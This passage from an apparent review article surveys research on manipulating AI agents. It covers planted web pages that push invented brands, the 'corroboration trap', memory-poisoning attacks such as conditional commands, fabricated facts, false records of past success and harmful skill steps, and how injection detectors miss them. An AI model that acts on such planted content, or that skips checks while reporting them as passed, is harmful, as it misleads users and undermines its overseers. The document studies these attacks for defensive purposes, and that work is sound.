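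| Fooled rate (%) | Standard: assertion | Standard: camouflage | Standard: corroboration | Cautionary: assertion | Cautionary: camouflage | Cautionary: corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
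| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59.4 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 29.7 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.6 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.7 | 59.3 | 69.4 | 35.5 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 37.5 |

Only 64 of the 120 questions have an invented brand, and the rates are consistent with about 64 runs each. Kimi K3's 10.9%, for example, corresponds to 7 runs in 64. A ten-point gap between two cells could easily be chance. The averages over all ten agents are steadier, and under the standard prompt they rise from 43% with direct assertion to 48% with camouflage and 51% with corroboration. Under each prompt, eight of the ten agents had a higher fooled rate with corroboration than with direct assertion, though the eight were not the same for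 both prompts.

Agents also got worse at noticing signs of manipulation in the evidence, such as several pages with a common origin or a certificate that nobody could trace. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scored them on this from 0 to 2. Under the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 with direct assertion to 0.33 with corroboration. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

In one published run, a user asked which of three brands of children's shoes to choose, two of which were invented. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened what looked like press comparisons and an encyclopedia entry. It reported finding reliable information only on the two invented brands and declined to assess the third because it had found nothing about that brand. The attacker had supplied better documentation for the invented brands than the corpus contained for the real one.

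In all three runs that Bi and colleagues print, the question includes an invented brand name. In the Apollo-9 test, however, the user asked about bracelets in general and the chatbots mentioned the product unprompted. HAE-GEO's rates are thus closer to the risk for someone who has already seen an advertisement than to the risk for someone just starting to look.

### The cautionary prompt and the limits of checking

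The cautionary prompt lowered the average fooled rate at every level, by about 12 to 15 percentage points. It helped some agents far more than others. Kimi K3's rate with direct assertion fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rates hardly changed.

The cautionary prompt did make agents check more. Under the standard prompt, they verified a brand, in the strict sense defined above, in about 2% of exposed runs. Under the cautionary prompt, they did so in 17.1% of runs with direct assertion, 17.1% with camouflage and 17.2% with corroboration. Although agents checked at nearly the same rate across these three levels, endorsement under the cautionary prompt rose from 28.6% to 36.3% to 38.6% as the false claims became better supported.

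Bi and colleagues infer that checking was less likely to change the agent's mind when the false evidence was more elaborate. This is plausible because honest pages should contain nothing about an invented brand, so an agent that looks for independent evidence finds nothing to contradict the false pages. In another printed run, the agent searched for complaints and failed inspections of a fake power-bank brand, found none, and concluded correctly that a clean record didn't make the brand reliable. But an agent could also take the lack of complaints as reassurance, particularly if it has just read five pages of praise.

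This can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 17% of runs included a check. Endorsement rose by 10 points overall. If the rise had come only from those runs, endorsement in them would have had to go up by nearly 60 points. It seems more likely that much of the rise came from the other 83%, where the agent read more convincing pages and accepted them without an independent check.

The recovery figures are too sparse to settle this. Under the cautionary prompt, in runs where the agent adopted a fake brand and then verified it, the agent recovered in 9 of 11 runs (81.8%) with direct assertion, and in 6 of 9 and 2 of 3 runs (both 66.7%) at the other two levels. The standard prompt produced two such runs per level.

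The labels are uncertain too. In the power-bank run just described, the software took the words "recommends the brand repeatedly" in the agent's notes as a sign that the agent had adopted the brand, and so later recorded a recovery. But the agent was describing a web page it distrusted and had probably never adopted the brand. Bi and colleagues point out this labeling error. The software also can't detect adoptions by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose records contain no text between tool calls and the final answer, so nobody knows how often that model recovered.

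Checking makes agents more expensive to run. The cautionary prompt added an average of 1.82 searches and page openings per question and raised token use by 24.5%. The increase in tokens ranged from under 9% for GLM-5.2 to 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. The extra checking didn't always help much. GPT-5.6 Sol used 28% more tokens but endorsed fake brands about as often as it did without the prompt.

The judge model's usefulness scores also fell, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on the scale from 0 to 2. This probably overstates the loss, because the judge wasn't told which brands were fake and could give an answer credit for recommending one. Under the standard prompt, all ten agents scored higher for usefulness with planted pages than without them, which is hard to explain otherwise. On the clean web, the cautionary prompt lowered usefulness for five agents and raised it for four, in every case by less than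 0.1. For a user whose searches return no planted pages, the prompt would therefore do little harm beyond using extra tokens.

Reasoning before answering also helped. Bi and colleagues ran Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B on matched questions with explicit reasoning on and off. Under the standard prompt, reasoning lowered the fooled rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8. Under the cautionary prompt, it lowered the rate from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8. Both models were also better at recognising manipulated evidence with reasoning on. Reasoning and the cautionary prompt together worked better than either alone in these two models, but the fooled rate stayed above 20%.

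### Separating looks, relevance and truth

A planted page can be well presented, relevant and false. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the agent's search engine with a simulator in which a language model writes one short document for each search. The simulator separately controls whether the document looks trustworthy, whether it is relevant and whether it is factually correct. A document made to look untrustworthy has the address of a known misleading website and reads like clickbait, but its content can still be true.

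The experiment reduced the share of documents with one property to 50% or 0%, while keeping the other two properties at 100%. Together with the fully reliable setting, this makes seven conditions. In each condition, twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of two question sets, with at most 100 searches per question, for a total of 33,600 runs. Six were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The other six were open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained to search. All of these systems are small or old by current standards, so the differences between kinds of bad evidence matter more than the absolute rates.

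Several open agents were unaffected by how reputable a source looked. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent, answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly whether its documents looked reputable or disreputable. Ignoring appearance did no harm here because the documents were true, but it would leave the agent exposed to a false page that looked disreputable. By contrast, GPT-5 mini at high effort ran out of searches without answering in 63% of runs when every source looked disreputable and in 32% when every source looked reputable. Some agents, including the GPT-5 models, also began to name particular sources or websites in their searches.

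False documents did more damage than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent, declined to answer in 38% of runs when every document was irrelevant. When every document was relevant but false, it declined in only 15% of runs and gave a wrong answer in 80%. An agent can tell that a page about a siege of Sparta doesn't answer a question about a composer, but it has no such clue when a false page is relevant.

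Agents did better when only half of the documents were false. GPT-5 mini at medium effort then answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 81% when all the documents were true and 31% when all were false. Rousseau and colleagues note that the false documents in their simulator were not written to agree with each other, while the true ones all drew on the same facts. An agent that searched several times could therefore pick out the answer that kept recurring. Cross-checking should work under these conditions, which HAE-GEO's corroborating pages are designed to remove.

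Some of the agents' apparent resistance to false evidence comes from memory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, GPT-5 mini at medium effort was right 60% of the time even when every relevant document was false, compared with 66% with no search at all. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions the models couldn't answer from training, every system's accuracy fell almost to zero when the documents were false. A test built from familiar facts can therefore overstate how well an agent rejects false evidence.

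Counting correct answers alone treats an agent that admits ignorance the same as one that confidently repeats a lie. Rousseau and colleagues therefore propose a reliability-aware score. It starts from the reliability of the evidence, ρ, which is the product of the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual:

ρ = T × R × F

A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or malformed one scores 0. If the agent abstains or uses up its searches, it scores 1 − ρ. Suppose half of the documents are false and the other two properties are at 100%. Then ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and abstaining earns half a point. In this condition GPT-5 mini at low effort was right in 55% of runs, abstained in about 26% and was wrong in the rest, so its score is

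0.55 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.68

Search-R1 was right in 51% of runs, nearly as many as the other system, but it never abstained, so it scores only 0.51. The gap between the two scores reflects the wrong answers Search-R1 would have given a user.

An agent can score well without ever finishing. GPT-5 mini at high effort has the best score when a property is at 0%, although it used up its 100 searches without answering in about two thirds of those runs. The researchers acknowledge that this is a design choice and suggest that exhausting the budget could earn less credit than saying "I don't know".

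### Whether more searching makes an agent safer

Bi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by comparing interactive and one-shot search, again with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B. In the one-shot version, the model made one search, received the full text of the top-ranked pages and then had to answer. Interactive search reduced endorsement of fake brands for both models under both prompts, and the reduction was largest for Qwen3.8. The advantage remained on questions where the model encountered a fake brand in both versions, so missing the planted pages doesn't fully explain it.

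The interactive agents avoided the bad recommendation more often, but they did not reliably recognise the manipulation and were hardly better at explaining what was wrong with the evidence. In most conditions, their answers were equally or slightly less useful.

The two versions also differ in how they read pages. The one-shot model has to take in all the top pages at once, while the interactive agent reads only what it chooses to open. Some of the benefit may come from that choice, or from reading pages one after another. The number of searches also doesn't predict much across different models. Although three of the four agents that made the fewest calls in HAE-GEO were the three most often fooled under the standard prompt, the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, made about six calls per question and was fooled 40% of the time on average, slightly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which made nearly twelve.

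In DeepStress, when every document was false, GPT-5 mini gave a wrong answer in 26% of runs at low effort and 8% at high effort. But it was right less often at high effort, in 24% of runs compared with 29% at low effort. The longer search mostly turned wrong answers and abstentions into runs with no answer. Averaged over all twelve systems and the three properties, the cost per question nearly doubled as document quality fell from 100% to 0%, while the share of correct answers dropped from 66% to 30%.

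SearchGEO and WARP, two other studies from 2026, also let agents search over several rounds. Bi and colleagues describe SearchGEO as a controlled test of manipulated web evidence. Like HAE-GEO, it uses invented targets and compares each attack with a clean version of the web, but it doesn't measure whether an agent recovers after adopting a false claim. WARP doesn't measure recovery either. As Rousseau and colleagues summarise it, WARP's attacker poisons existing pages of user-generated content that research agents retrieve repeatedly, and so steers the reports they write. Unlike the makers of the Apollo-9, this attacker doesn't need to build a new page's reputation. And if the same page comes back for many different queries, an agent that rewords its search to check a claim may well find the same false evidence again.

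## False entries in an agent's own memory

A false web page can mislead an agent only while the page is in its context. If the agent saves the page's claim to its memory, the claim can affect later tasks too. For example, the office agent might save an emailed claim that small invoices no longer need the phone call, and act on it six weeks later. An employee who investigated would find a note that the agent itself had written.

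A planted file in a document collection keeps the attacker's wording, and an upload log may show who added it. An agent usually rewords what it saves to memory, and most systems have no reliable record of which email or page an entry came from. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first session, the agent receives an input that includes the attacker's document and adds entries to its memory. In a later session, the user makes a new request, the retriever picks entries from the updated memory, and the model produces an output. The attacker's document is not present in the later session, so a filter that checks that session finds only a genuine request and an entry from the agent's own memory.

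### Four ways to write an entry

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels for writing to an agent's memory by what starts the write and what determines its content.

The simplest way to add an entry to an agent's memory is an explicit instruction. For example, a clerk tells an office agent to remember that Maria approves invoices on Fridays, and the agent stores exactly that. An attacker can do the same through indirect prompt injection, by hiding a similar command in a web page that the agent reads.

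The second channel is a standing policy, set by the developer's instructions, of saving useful facts. When the printing firm emails its holiday dates, for example, the agent decides to save them without a specific request. An attacker therefore needs only a false statement that looks worth saving.

Compaction can also write to memory. When the agent's context nears its limit or a session ends, the model summarizes the history and the software saves the summary. After the agent processes sixty invoices, the summary might include the claim that the printer always bills in two parts. The model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can get a claim into the summary by repeating it across several documents.

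Finally, some agents save procedures they learn from experience. For example, the office agent fails to match an invoice to its order, discovers that it has to search by order number, and saves the steps as a "skill" for next time. If an attacker has slipped a harmful step into a task that otherwise succeeds, the agent may save that step too. Dash and colleagues argue that an agent that refines its own skills could entrench the harmful step, because each run without an error looks like confirmation that the skill works.

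### MPBench and two agent systems

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and file handling. In each case, the agent first does a task that involves planted text, and a judge model checks whether the attacker's instruction has reached the agent's memory. In a second session, the agent gets a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry.

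The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES, two agent systems with persistent memory, both running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They calculated the rate of use only over cases in which the agent had saved the entry, so multiplying it by the rate of saving gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish, shown under "Both".

| Attack (%) | OpenClaw: saved | Used if saved | Both | HERMES: saved | Used if saved | Both |
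|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| Fabricated fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False record of past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Harmful step in a skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

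A conditional command takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion, so the memory write seems to follow from the user's own words. OpenClaw has no channel for turning experience into skills, so the last attack doesn't apply to it.

Each attack's end-to-end success rate was at most 10% on OpenClaw and between 26% and 70% on HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and a low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model receives an entry only if it calls a memory search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents become easier to poison as they write and retrieve memories more freely. Two systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference in loading would explain why OpenClaw used so few of the false entries it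 had saved.

In MPBench's email, Slack and web tasks, the planted text arrived in a labelled block next to the request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. In a real deployment, a tool would return this text. One model in the study by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues accepted false records only when a tool returned them, so MPBench may understate the risk for some models.

### Why detectors miss fabricated facts

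Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The researchers grouped the attacks by whether they had a recognisable signal, such as a command or heavy repetition. Those without one were fabricated facts, false records of success and harmful steps in skills. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, did best, catching 84% of attacks with a signal but only 43% of those without, and flagging 1% of harmless inputs. The other three detectors caught between 11% and 28% of the attacks without a signal.

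These detectors look for text meant to direct the agent, and a plausible false statement contains none. Retraining one detector, PIGuard, on memory poisoning raised its detection of attacks without a signal from 18% to 47%, but adapting PromptArmor did not improve detection.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a planted memory has no effect until a relevant request arrives. Their attacker controls one document the user gives the agent, but can't see the model's weights, the memory or any later conversation.

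The researchers paired documents with attack goals to make 700 test cases. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases the goal concerned conversation, such as making the assistant believe that the user prefers a certain brand. The other 200 concerned actions, such as sending exported files to an outside address. The researchers wanted one reusable template that would work for all the cases. To find it, an attacking model proposed templates, and a second model explained why failed ones hadn't produced the intended memory.

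With this template, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of the conversation cases. An older attack, which puts the false claim in an invented user review, succeeded 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 but 79% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro. So a model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist another.

For the later stages, the researchers took 200 goals of each kind and started a new session without the original document. Half of the requests were related to the planted memory. The table gives the results for these related requests, but its saving rates come from the full set of 700 cases. The "Whole attack" figures come from a separate analysis that follows the same memory through all three stages.

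| Model (%) | Conversation: saved | Retrieved | Used | Whole attack | Action: saved | Retrieved | Used | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 41.0 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 58.0 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 52.0 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 60.0 |
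| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | – | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | – |

(An appendix to the paper gives DeepSeek's saving rate for conversation goals as 82.2% instead of 96.2%.)

A planted memory had the most effect when it looked like helpful background. Models often treated an invented health condition or financial problem as a real constraint and adapted their advice to it. When the request was unrelated to the memory, the whole attack succeeded in at most 1% of conversation cases and 5% of action cases.

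Those low rates depend on the retriever, which here was a language model that chose relevant memories. An embedding retriever, which always returns a fixed number of memories, returned the planted action memories for at least 98% of unrelated requests when it had to pick 5 from a store of 40 to 60. With this retriever, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the whole attack succeeds for 10% to 28% of unrelated action requests on models other than Claude. The estimate is rough because its rates of use are taken from fewer than 20 cases per model.

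How a system writes memories also affects how often it saves false ones. In some products, a separate program called the memory manager decides what to save after each exchange. The manager in this study saw the user's request and the agent's reply but not the document, so it could save false content from the document only if the reply repeated it. For GPT-5.5, this reduced the rate of saving action memories from 91.5% to 46.5%. The rate also depended on which model the manager used. Given the same GPT-5.4 transcripts, a manager running on Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 27% of cases, compared with 76% for one running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

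### Stage rates and end-to-end rates

In the paper's headline result, planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. This range comes from the "used" column for action goals, which covers only cases where the false memory is already in the agent's context, so it doesn't measure how often a malicious document leads to a harmful action.

Multiplying the three stage rates gives a better estimate, but can still be wrong, because a model may treat the memories it would save differently from those it would refuse. Suppose half of an attacker's goals are mild and half severe. An agent saves 90% of the mild memories and uses 80% of those it is given, while it saves 10% of the severe ones and uses 40%. Measured separately, the rates are 50% for saving and 60% for use, which multiply to 30%. The true end-to-end rate, assuming perfect retrieval, is

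½ × (0.9 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.38

The separate figures are too low because the agent mostly saves the memories it is also willing to use. To avoid this problem, the coupled analysis checks each case i for all three outcomes and counts a success only if all three occur:

E2E = (1/N) Σᵢ I_saved,ᵢ × I_retrieved,ᵢ × I_used,ᵢ

In the stage-by-stage tests, by contrast, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the attacker's goal, then used the model's wording of it. If a model refused, they used the wording from a more compliant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 43.5% of the action goals, so its 60% rate of use was measured on many memories that it would never have saved. The researchers chose this design because Claude saved too few planted memories for them to estimate the later stages separately.

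The coupled rate can be higher or lower than the product of the stage rates. For Claude and conversation goals, the product is 40% and the coupled rate is 52%. For GPT-5.4 and action goals, the product is 79% and the coupled rate is 63%. Most of the GPT-5.4 gap comes from saving, since the model saved about 80% of the action memories in the coupled analysis and 97% in the main test. The researchers may have used a different run or version of the attack.

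The coupled figures are the better guide to overall risk, and the stage rates help show where a model resists. Claude resisted action goals almost entirely at the saving stage. It saved 3 of the 100 action memories paired with related requests, but acted on all 3.

### When the agent can check the true value

Most of these false memories were invented preferences that nothing else in the agent's context contradicted. A Stanford student project tested a harder case for the attacker, in which a simulated finance assistant also had correct memories and a user profile. The students used reinforcement learning to train a model to plant false facts, such as a wrong rent, in the assistant's memory. The assistant ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In about half of the tests, it also saw part of the user's account records, though never the answer.

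The retriever put the false memory in the top five in 96.5% of 600 tests, but the assistant gave the false value in only 53 of them, or 8.8%. The rate was 10.7% without account records and 6.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant mostly resisted the false memory even without the records, probably in large part because of the correct memories and the profile. The attack's success rate also varied by fact, from 24% for the user's pay to 0% for a budget goal.

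A small side test supports the same conclusion. When its context contained a handwritten false memory, the assistant used that memory in 5 of 18 answers if looking up the facts was optional, and in 1 of 18 if the setup pushed it to look them up. The office agent could similarly check a remembered account number against a supplier register, but it couldn't check a remembered claim that the clerk dislikes phone calls, because no register records that preference.

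### False records of past work

Some agents save each completed task and its reasoning as an example for similar tasks later. MINJA, an attack Dong and colleagues published in 2025, plants false examples through ordinary use of the agent. The attacker shares the agent's memory with other users and needs no direct access to the store.

The attacker asks a normal question with some extra text, called an indication prompt, that leads the agent to include a false step in its reasoning, such as a claim that one supplier's records now appear under another supplier's name. The attacker then asks again with less and less of the extra text, until the agent repeats the false step without it. The stored record looks like an ordinary question followed by the agent's own reasoning, and it resembles the questions that other users will ask. Separate memories for each user would prevent this attack, although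 a user who opens a malicious document could still poison their own memory.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used a document to plant the false examples in the memory of a data-analysis agent built on the MetaGPT framework and running on GPT-4o. The document looks like project notes and contains code that builds a store of past experiences when the agent runs it. Ten of the store's 110 records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. Each of these has a label presenting the shortcut as a proven method.

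The agent then retrieved records for 12 everyday requests. It searched by shared words and by embeddings, took the top three from each search and merged the results. Of the 48 records retrieved, 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up 9% of the store. Random selection would have returned four or five poisoned records. Merging the two searches helped the attacker because a record needed to rank in the top three in only one of them.

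Srivastava and He describe the result as a lasting drift in behaviour, but they measured only retrieval, not how often the agent would have copied a shortcut. MPBench provides some evidence on this, since HERMES followed a false record of success in about a third of the cases where it had saved one. Srivastava and He's experiment also assumes an agent that runs code it finds in documentation. That is already a serious weakness, and an attacker could use it to do harm without touching the memory.

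### Semantic Norm Drift

A false policy can be harder to recognise than a false fact, because agents are supposed to follow policies. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied an attack they call Semantic Norm Drift, in which someone uploads a document disguised as a compliance rule to a store that three agents share. Nothing in the store marks the document as an outside upload. The agents retrieve it as guidance and begin to report information that real policy forbids, such as customer or patient numbers. After each session, the system writes their reports back to the store, where they can reinforce the false rule.

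The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 on finance and 20 on health records, in a store with 90 genuine ones. In their main test model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 65 of the 70 increased the number of reports containing the forbidden identifier. For these 65, the share of the three agents' outputs containing the identifier rose by an average of 69 percentage points. In four other small open models, the share rose by 51 to 64 points. The main model cited the planted document as authority in its reasoning in 59 of the 65 cases.

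Ahad and colleagues then followed 14 of the most effective documents through 20 sessions on four models. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without the identifier had fallen to 19% of its starting level, where it stayed. A company would therefore have little time to notice the problem before it reached its full extent.

Two of the four safety classifiers tested, one of them trained on memory poisoning, never flagged the planted documents or the resulting reports. In the paper's results, the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, which contradicts the abstract's claim that none of the four flagged any of the documents or reports.

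The paper's best-known claim is that investigators would blame the model. Ahad and colleagues gave 64 confirmed failures to three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent's mistake. One method attributed all 64 to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. No human investigators took part, and the "64 of 64" figure comes only from the worst of the three methods.

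The paper also offers a proof that an audit of the model can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, because both could produce the same session logs. But auditors can also run the model with an empty memory, and if the violations stop, the memory is the likely cause. The researchers' own diagnostic method similarly removes stored documents one at a time and reruns the agents. It found the responsible document in 21 of 24 usable cases. The practical danger is that a company retrains its model without thinking to check the memory.

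Other features of the setup make the harm hard to measure. A text search found the forbidden identifier in 19% of outputs, while a judge model found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues say the judge also recognised identifiers that reports described but did not name. A report that alludes to customer numbers is presumably less harmful than one that prints them. The main test model helped write many of the planted documents, which could make it unusually receptive to them, although the four other models responded too. Human raters were supposed to screen out suspicious documents, but on the published scale, the screening rule kept those they had found most concerning, so either the scale or the rule must be misprinted.

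### Attempts and demonstrations outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant favourable memories in people's AI assistants. They typically used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and one a security firm. Free software for adding such buttons was available.

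The prompt appears in the user's own message box, so it seems to come from the user and is harder for the assistant to reject than a command hidden in a document. Its effects could also go beyond favouring one company, because an assistant that comes to trust a whole website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

However, Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many memories or recommendations changed. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own Copilot. The 31 companies were planting the prompts, so Ahad and colleagues misread Microsoft's figures when they describe these companies as organisations caught in a cycle of retraining their models.

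In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a conditional command could work on a consumer product, Google's Gemini. He hid instructions in a document telling Gemini to save false facts about the user once the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". The facts then stayed in Gemini's long-term memory. His demonstration did not include a success rate.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these aren't general success rates. The results do show that the laboratory setup was similar enough to the real products for the attacks to save false memories there too. Neither these tests nor Microsoft's count measures how often a planted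 memory has harmed a real user.

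## What a long context does to evidence and instructions

An agent can also go wrong when nobody has planted anything and everything it needs is still in its context. For example, the office agent skips the required phone call after sixty invoices.

Since the first invoice, the text has grown longer and the rule has moved further back in it. The context now also holds the account numbers of dozens of other suppliers, which can act as distractors, and the agent has taken hundreds of steps, many of which depend on earlier ones. Length, position, distractors and steps normally grow together, so a drop in accuracy late in a session doesn't show which of them caused it. This matters because shortening the text should help if length is the cause, but can do harm if later steps need the deleted part.

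### How attention spreads over a long text

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Each layer of a model contains many small units called attention heads. As the model produces a token, each head scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. The conversion from scores to weights, known as softmax, gives token i with score sᵢ the weight

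αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a single token carries the evidence, and its score exceeds those of n − 1 equal rivals by d. Its weight is then

α = e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if at least m rivals score within d of the evidence, the evidence's weight can't exceed 1 / (1 + m e^(−d)).

| Tokens competing (n) | Weight of the evidence, d = 8 | Weight of the evidence, d = 12 |
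|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.14 |

If the evidence's attention score leads every other token's by 8, the evidence gets three quarters of the attention weight among 1,000 tokens but only about 3% among 100,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that keeping half the weight among n tokens takes a lead of about ln n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. A fairly small increase in the lead therefore makes up for a text a hundred times longer, but the model has to have learned to produce that increase.

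In practice, competing tokens have different attention scores. The more of them there are, the higher their top score is likely to be, and it may exceed the evidence's score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats this as a second cause of failure, alongside dilution. According to *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026), the spread of scores also affects how many tokens share most of the attention weight.

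The formula describes one head, but a model combines many heads over many layers. Even in a single layer, low weight on the evidence does not necessarily change the result. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) gives the example of a layer that has learned to cancel whatever irrelevant tokens contribute to the average.

Developers can also change the calculation. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one design that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, and another that shortlists documents before the softmax. The formula therefore explains how a long text can weaken evidence, but it can't predict how much a particular model's answers will worsen.

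### Distractors

Leads of this size occur in practice. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured them in Llama 3.1 8B, in the few attention heads most responsible for finding relevant passages. The passage with the answer led meaningless filler by 7 to 10, but led hard distractors (Wikipedia passages on the same subject without the answer) by only 2 to 3.

Because the weights are exponential, that difference is large. If the evidence has a lead of 8 over filler and 2.5 over hard distractors, it gets a weight of 0.75 against 999 filler tokens. Replacing 100 of those with tokens from hard distractors cuts the weight to 0.11, and replacing all of them cuts it to 0.01, so the first 100 cause most of the drop.

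Accuracy followed a similar curve. Gao and colleagues tested three open models on questions from four standard sets, filling contexts of 128,000 tokens with varying shares of hard distractors. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

Removing some of the distractors may therefore achieve little. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens and removed either hard distractors or random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy about equally, so the gain came from shortening the text. Removing the hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, where one version had almost no hard distractors left and the other had almost nothing else. They also tried to sharpen the model's attention by changing the softmax after training, but this lowered accuracy at every proportion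 of distractors.

When the office agent needs the printing firm's account number, other suppliers' pages are hard distractors. Keeping them out of the context should help more than deleting half of them later. However, the models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and they answered questions from documents without acting as agents.

Earlier tests by the database company Chroma showed that distractors do more damage as the context grows, according to Gao and colleagues' summary. Chroma published the tests in 2025 in *Context Rot*, a report whose title became a common name for the decline in models' performance in long contexts.

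### Position and length

Earlier research on long contexts mostly concerned position. In its best-known result, "lost in the middle", Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models used information at the start and end of a text well but tended to neglect the middle.

The position of text in the context also matters for agents. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random text before or after a task description. The performance of two agents, running on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, declined faster when the text came after the description, separating it from the work.

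In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length does harm by itself. They first checked that models could still find the evidence. With multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

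Du and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the filler, so it could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but with up to 30,000 positions between them. On a task that required adding three numbers from a list of fifty, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. Dilution can't explain this, because blocked tokens receive no attention weight. The researchers suspect the cause is a positional bias that models acquire in training.

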